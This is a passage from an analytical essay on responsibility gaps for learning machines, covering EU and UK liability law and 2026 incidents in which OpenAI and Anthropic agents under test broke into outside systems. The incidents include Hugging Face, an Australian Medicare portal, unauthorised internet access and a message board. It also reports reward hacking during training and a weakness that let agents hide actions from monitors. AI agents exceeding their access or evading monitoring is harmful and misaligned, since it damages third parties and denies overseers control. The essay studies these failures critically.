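Trystan Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap: Autonomous Systems, the Responsibility Gap, and Moral Entanglement*, worries that computing professionals can accept praise for their systems but refuse to put the harm right as long as it is unclear who is responsible. He argues that they must take responsibility even when they are not to blame, because of their special connection to what they made. He calls legal liability a mere workaround because it doesn't answer the moral question. He is right about that, but a cyclist in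 hospital probably needs compensation more urgently than an answer to the moral question.

### Liability for updates in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), entitles people to compensation when a defective product injures them or damages their private property or data. The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was at fault, as the law firm Eversheds Sutherland explains in *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Software counts as a product. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the effects of any ability it has to keep learning after it is sold.

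Under the directive, a product can be within the manufacturer's control just because the manufacturer has "the ability to supply software updates or upgrades". Normally, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software within its control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

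This would remove an excuse that Matthias gave manufacturers. As long as the maker of the robot dog could still send it new software, the maker could not avoid paying for the child's injury just by showing that the dog had learned to gallop in the family's flat. The executive stuck on the 34th floor would get nothing, because the directive does not cover the harm of missing a meeting.

The cyclist has a good claim if the manufacturer delayed its correction after forty near misses. If the owner postponed the update, the manufacturer might argue that the missing update was outside its control. But if a court still held the manufacturer liable, the owner's carelessness would not reduce what it owed the cyclist, because only the victim's own fault can reduce that amount. If nobody was careless, the manufacturer would still have to pay if the car was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

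The company would have one important defence left. It could prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the car was within the company's control. This is harder than showing that the company itself didn't know. Member states may remove the defence for certain products, or keep existing national rules that exclude it. When the defence succeeds, the victim may have to rely on a national compensation scheme, if there is one.

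The directive also makes de Jong's problem less serious for victims. If the taxi's developer and the camera's supplier are both liable, the cyclist can claim full compensation from either, and the companies can divide the cost between themselves afterwards.

Liability under the directive doesn't establish who deserves blame. A manufacturer can be liable because it was able to send an update, even if it had no reason to think that anyone needed one. That may be a good rule for compensation, since the manufacturer can insure itself and spread the cost over all its customers, but it would be a bad way to assign blame. The directive also sensibly provides that a better version doesn't by itself show that the old one was defective. Victims still depend on national law for claims based on fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025,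 according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026).

The new rules cover products put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, by the law firm Jones Day, warns that a substantial modification or update may bring one under the new rules. Member states must pass their own laws by the same date. In June 2026, Jones Day found that only Hungary had done so, while ten other countries, including Germany, had published drafts. Shortly before the deadline, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had still not published a draft, although its government expected to meet the deadline.

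### The user and the company in Britain

Britain is considering similar rules. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). Parliament has already passed the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which deals with de Jong's problem for self-driving vehicles by assigning people their roles in advance.

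Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle can still drive itself safely and legally. For the private car, this would presumably be the manufacturer. The owner would be the "user-in-charge", meaning someone in a position to control the car who isn't controlling it. PACTS's *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024) explains that she is responsible for matters such as roadworthiness, and for taking over when the car prompts her to, but not for how it drives itself. The taxi would need a licensed operator, with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey.

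Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the user-in-charge can take over at any moment but generally commits no offence through the way the car drives itself, so the power to stop a car isn't enough to make someone criminally liable for its driving. She can lose this protection if the car demands that she take control and she doesn't do so in time. The demand must be noticeable, and the car must give her enough time to get ready, drive safely while she does, and cope safely if she doesn't respond. Uber's car, by contrast, gave Vasquez almost no warning.

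The protection would not have covered Vasquez or Joshua Brown, because both were supposed to be monitoring their vehicles. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The Act therefore distinguishes between people who merely can intervene and people who have to keep watching so that they can intervene in time. Nyholm's term "supervised agency" doesn't make this distinction.

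Even so, a user-in-charge may deserve blame when she has committed no crime. Suppose she looks up from her book, sees that the car is about to hit a cyclist, has plenty of time to brake, and goes back to reading. She would apparently commit no driving offence, because the car hasn't issued a demand to take control. Morally, she is at least as bad as the man with the dog, who watches an accident he could easily prevent. The Act, however, makes it an offence to use a self-driving car that is in a dangerous state if the danger would have been obvious to a careful user when she switched the feature on.

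If an authorised vehicle breaks traffic law, the government may suspend or withdraw its authorisation without showing that the company was careless. The government can therefore stop the car too, but losing an authorisation, like paying compensation, doesn't prove guilt. A careful company could lose its authorisation after an unlucky crash, and a company might also keep its authorisation for years despite being careless.

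Most of these rules are not yet in force. By 12 June 2026, the government had brought into force only two of the provisions on vehicle use. Since January, these have extended the existing offences of tampering with vehicles and fitting unsuitable parts to cover software. The sections on authorised companies, operators and users-in-charge had not yet taken effect. Carrilho, writing for the website Net Zero Compare in September 2026, gave 2027 as the government's target for full implementation.

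### A stop button for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act sets requirements that companies must meet before any harm occurs. Under Article 14, they must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Besides being able to stop a system safely, the overseers must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it is going wrong, and disregard or reverse its output. They also need to know about the tendency to trust automatic systems too much.

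The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as choosing job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars, which have their own EU safety rules, but the European Commission must take its requirements into account when it makes new rules for cars. Article 14 probably wouldn't apply to Matthias's lift either, since a system that only makes a service more efficient doesn't count as a safety component.

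A recruiter who oversees hiring software shows what Article 14 leaves open. Suppose the software, like the algorithm Lauwaert and Oimann describe, ignores every cover letter written by a woman. The recruiter can overrule any single rejection, but each may look reasonable by itself, and she would have to compare many to notice the pattern. If her employer gives her ten seconds per applicant, she is hardly to blame for missing it, even though she could have stopped the software at any time, and the employer may well be to blame for setting that limit. If the developer gave her no way to overrule the software, that is a reason to blame the developer, just as there is reason to blame the trainer who didn't teach his dog to let go.

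The regulation that postponed Article 14 also bans AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026. The ban is relevant to the dispute between X and its users over Grok's images. It covers users who set out to make such material and companies whose systems foreseeably and repeatedly produce it, unless the companies have reasonable safeguards to prevent this and correct misuse that they observe or others report. Where a company keeps effective control of its system, for instance by offering it on a website, those safeguards can include following up cases of misuse. A company therefore can't escape the ban just by showing that a user asked for the image, and users who set out to make such material are covered even if the company's safeguards were poor.

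## AI agents stopped days after the harm (OpenAI, 2026)

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent here is a language model that uses a computer to carry out a task by itself. OpenAI began to stop the agents on 19 July and found out the next day that they were probably the attackers. By the end of September, OpenAI had twice paused some of its training, and its competitor Anthropic had also paused some. Matthias's claim that doing without learning machines is not a realistic option was mostly a prediction. We can compare it with what these two companies did in 2026, when they had strong reasons to stop such machines.

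### What OpenAI knew before the attack

The agents were taking a test of how well they could exploit security flaws. OpenAI says in its technical report that a research model it never intended to release accounted for much of the activity. OpenAI had disabled some of the usual safeguards so that the test would measure what the models could really do. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and no programmer had written a rule that led them to do it. They were looking for a way to pass the test. So far, this is the kind of case Matthias describes.

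But OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene. In late May, a team there noticed that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June an alarm went off. The staff on call traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, security staff found that someone had taken control of it. They repaired the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

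The decision to resume is the hardest to excuse because it came after several warnings. In OpenAI's favour, its staff had fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and the leaders who handled the July problem didn't know about the message board or what it meant. The people who could have kept the tests closed lacked some information that others had, apparently without realising how much it mattered. Uber had a similar problem, since the engineers who understood its software may not have known what the operators were doing. Each person may have a partial excuse, but the company should have made sure warnings reached someone who could act on them.

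OpenAI more or less admits this. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published with the report on 26 August, says that they "should have". With the second wording, OpenAI accepts that it had a reason to stop the agents, and not only the power to do so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reads the technical report in the harsher way, as an account of warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

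### How the agents were stopped

According to Dubach, Hugging Face shut the agents out of its systems on 13 July, so the victims were the first to stop them. Nobody would hold Hugging Face's staff responsible for the attack just because they stopped it. They hadn't started the agents, and the agents weren't serving their purposes.

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The company didn't know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models only on 20 July, while investigating a new alarm about its own systems. It told Hugging Face the same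 day and the public a day later.

OpenAI then took some time to stop the agents. It ended the test on 19 and 20 July. By 23 July it had reported that every use of that family of research models was shut down, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly involved. But on 29 July it had to shut down another version from the same family, which it had overlooked and which hardly anyone was using. OpenAI has since begun to develop tools for halting tests quickly across the company. Nyholm's argument assumes that people can stop today's machines. OpenAI could do so in principle, but a company that runs many copies of a model has to find them all first.

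The attack was too fast and complicated for anyone to follow in detail. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. But nobody had to follow every event to stop the agents. As with Matthias's lift, an alarm about a bad result would have been enough, and the agents were at work for days, which left time to respond to one.

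OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, in which other programs check the agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because the company used what it learned from the incident to improve how its monitoring spots such behaviour. Still, before July it was already monitoring many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents in a similar way. Matthias may be right that no human could keep up with these agents unaided, but OpenAI had a tool that would have helped and did not use it in this test.

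The company has also changed its rules so that staff have 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause whatever caused it. On 27 June, the staff on call let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. It also makes ignorance a weaker excuse afterwards, because not knowing what the agents are doing is now a reason to stop them.

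Even so, OpenAI aims only to send the alert within 30 minutes of its system finding something suspicious, so an agent might have about an hour before anyone pauses it. That would have been soon enough in July but would be too slow for damage done in minutes. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without any human decision. The supervisor would then be another program, which may also be a learning machine. This need not create a responsibility gap. A fuse cuts the current without a human decision, and if it fails we can still ask whether the electrician fitted the right one. But someone would have to answer for choosing and testing the supervising program.

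More worryingly, these agents may have been able to hide their actions, whereas the lift couldn't hide an unanswered call. On 22 October the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified this. If an agent did avoid monitoring in this way, people would see no reason to stop it, because it had hidden its actions from them. The agent would then come close to Nyholm's exception for machines that people no longer control, even though they could in principle turn it off at any time.

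### The Medicare portal

A few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance. It was early on 19 June in Canberra and still 18 June in the United States. The agent had been assigned to research medical spending and retrieved non-public as well as public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information.

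Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The two incidents compare as follows.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| The agents gain access | 11 to 13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI finds out | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The victim notices | By 13 July, without help from OpenAI | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |

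OpenAI found the Medicare incident while reviewing old records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". By then there was nothing left to stop. Apparently nobody at OpenAI or in the Australian government knew in June that the agent was doing anything wrong.

The delay after 12 August is a different matter. OpenAI waited about four weeks, then emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI explained in the email that its agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. Other people might have done the same while OpenAI kept quiet. If a man learns that his dog has been getting into a neighbour's house through a broken door, he should tell the neighbour that day, if only because a burglar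 could use the same door.

The agent may have been unpredictable in June, but that didn't prevent OpenAI from writing to the government in August. OpenAI had the information and the means, and it had a duty to warn the people at risk. The delay therefore leaves no responsibility gap, even if the breach itself does.

### Who answered for the harm

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, began his appearance before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney with an apology. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The company's head, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Kwon also said the company had learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information, which suggests it had been waiting to find out more.

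Gunkel could make the same complaint about Kwon's apology that he made about Microsoft's. Kwon said that OpenAI should have handled its responsibilities better, but he described the breaches themselves as accidental. They were unintended, but on Köhler's view a harm is an accident only if everyone took due care, and the agent that got into the portal was running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI may have had good reasons for this, since it wanted to find out what its models could do, but it then had even more reason to watch them closely.

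OpenAI was less guarded about the Hugging Face incident, writing that it "should never have occurred". In the same post, OpenAI described the danger of AI agents taking actions "that no human directed". That description is accurate, and Matthias's argument starts from the same point. OpenAI accepted that weaknesses in its response to early warnings had contributed, and it didn't conclude that nobody was responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had had no malicious intent, but there was little reason to suspect malice, and a company can be negligent without it.

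The number of incidents also makes it harder to put them down to bad luck. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, though some of it may have been trivial. In one case, agents took already public information from the website of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

Anthropic had similar problems. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A letter to the company from US Rep. Casar's office points out that the earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public admission, so it discovered the incidents partly because of a competitor's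 disclosure.

In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic wrote that its checks before release had not shown that its models would behave this badly. This supports Matthias's point that testers can't work out everything a neural network may do. It partly excuses the earliest incident, but is a much weaker excuse for leaving that incident undiscovered for three months, because the records were available.

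### What the companies stopped, and for how long

Once OpenAI and Anthropic knew about the incidents, they halted agents that were running, which is the most direct way to interfere. They also paused training, which changes what future versions of a model will do.

| What the company stopped | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: the test and the research model behind the attack | From late July | The test was still disabled in OpenAI's report of 26 August, and the model was locked away |
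| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The run restarted |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days, until 1 October | Training resumed, with internet access barred |
| Anthropic: tests of its unreleased models' hacking ability | Briefly inside the company, longer outside it | Both had resumed by 31 August |
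| Anthropic: higher-risk parts of reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Most training had resumed by 31 August, but some parts were still paused |

OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that the pause was only partial, since smaller training runs and tests continued. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its largest run had restarted but that it was still holding back some smaller experimental ones.

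The September pause was broader and followed an incident in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to 25 September, but The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives a length that would mean the pause began on the 20th. OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents attack its defences, then fixed the weaknesses they found.

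Neither company has published a total cost. OpenAI cites "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in an effort that began in April, before it knew about the incidents. These are substantial commitments for competing companies, but both were evidently able to make them.

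Anthropic also gives an example of stopping before anyone got hurt. In February it noticed during training that its model Claude Mythos Preview was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. It threw away three days of training, changed the tasks and started again from an earlier version. An update like this can prevent harm because the company made it as soon as it saw the bad habit, long before releasing the model. The update did not prevent the later incidents, some of which involved a successor, Mythos 5, but it is good evidence that a developer can correct a machine while it is still learning.

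The remaining way to stop a system is to withhold its release. OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of its model Astra for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, which it declared sufficient on 1 September. Even then, it planned to let only a group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work at first. These precautions are consistent with Nyholm's design advice, and the delay presumably cost OpenAI some revenue.

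Withholding a model from release protects its would-be users but not the people it can harm during testing. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release, and it did its damage while OpenAI was testing it. The decision to test an agent that can reach other people's computers therefore matters as much as the decision to deploy it.

### Is stopping a realistic option?

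These pauses are evidence against a sweeping version of Matthias's claim. Companies can stop machines that learn, at great expense and while competing with rivals, and they did so when no court or regulator forced them to. A defender of Nyholm can add that the companies accepted at least some responsibility.

A defender of Matthias can answer that OpenAI stopped late, only partly and for a short time. It paused its training only after its agents had attacked another company, and it meant each pause to be temporary, which is different from giving up the technology. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops, so it evidently intends to keep going in between.

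Both are partly right, but the short pauses are enough to answer Matthias on blame. To excuse OpenAI, he would have to show that it had no realistic alternative to what it did in early July. It could have protected Hugging Face without giving up AI, by leaving one test closed for a few more weeks or watching it as closely as it was already watching other work. Within two months it had done both, which makes it hard to argue that either was unrealistic. The measures would have seemed a greater sacrifice before the attack than after it, but OpenAI could still have taken them and chose not to.

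Matthias has a better case about society as a whole. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became more powerful than it could control. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and its explanation was about what happens when one developer pauses to improve safety and others don't. By the summer it was pausing some of its training anyway, so a company may stop without promising to. But Anthropic had made clear that it wouldn't commit to stopping regardless of what its competitors did.

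Competition may explain why a company keeps building advanced models, but it doesn't excuse running a particular test carelessly. If Anthropic stopped building such models for good, other companies would probably build them, and the world might be no safer. But if OpenAI had kept its test closed in July, no competitor would have attacked Hugging Face in its place.

Anthropic similarly distinguishes between pacing within a company and pacing across the whole field. Within a company, it says, pacing means putting safety before speed when the two conflict, which the company can do alone. Pacing the field requires governments and companies to coordinate in a way that outsiders can verify. Anthropic says the world would benefit if the industry adopted such a mechanism as soon as possible, and the heads of both companies have called for a slowdown. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told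 reporters in August that it was also urgent to prepare for the same kind of development outside OpenAI.

The American government could do the most to bring about such a slowdown, but so far it has refused. In September President Donald Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot and intended to keep its lead. He had agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that same week to share information about the dangers of AI, so cooperation between the two countries is still possible. Trump's reason for not slowing down is much like the companies' own, except that his competitor is China.

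So Matthias's prediction that society will not give up these machines has held up well. But it gives less support to the responsibility gap, because Trump was describing a policy he had chosen, not something the United States was unable to do. He can be asked to defend that policy, as can the companies that wanted a different one but kept training in the meantime. Still, it would be odd to blame him for the breach of the Medicare portal. A government that allows fast driving has to answer for its speed limits, but a driver who hits someone while looking at his phone is to blame for the crash.

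Australia has responded with a task force, and the breach has strengthened its government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support rules requiring companies to report such breaches. Under such a rule, the government could have received the warning about four weeks earlier, though still after the agent's breach had ended in June.
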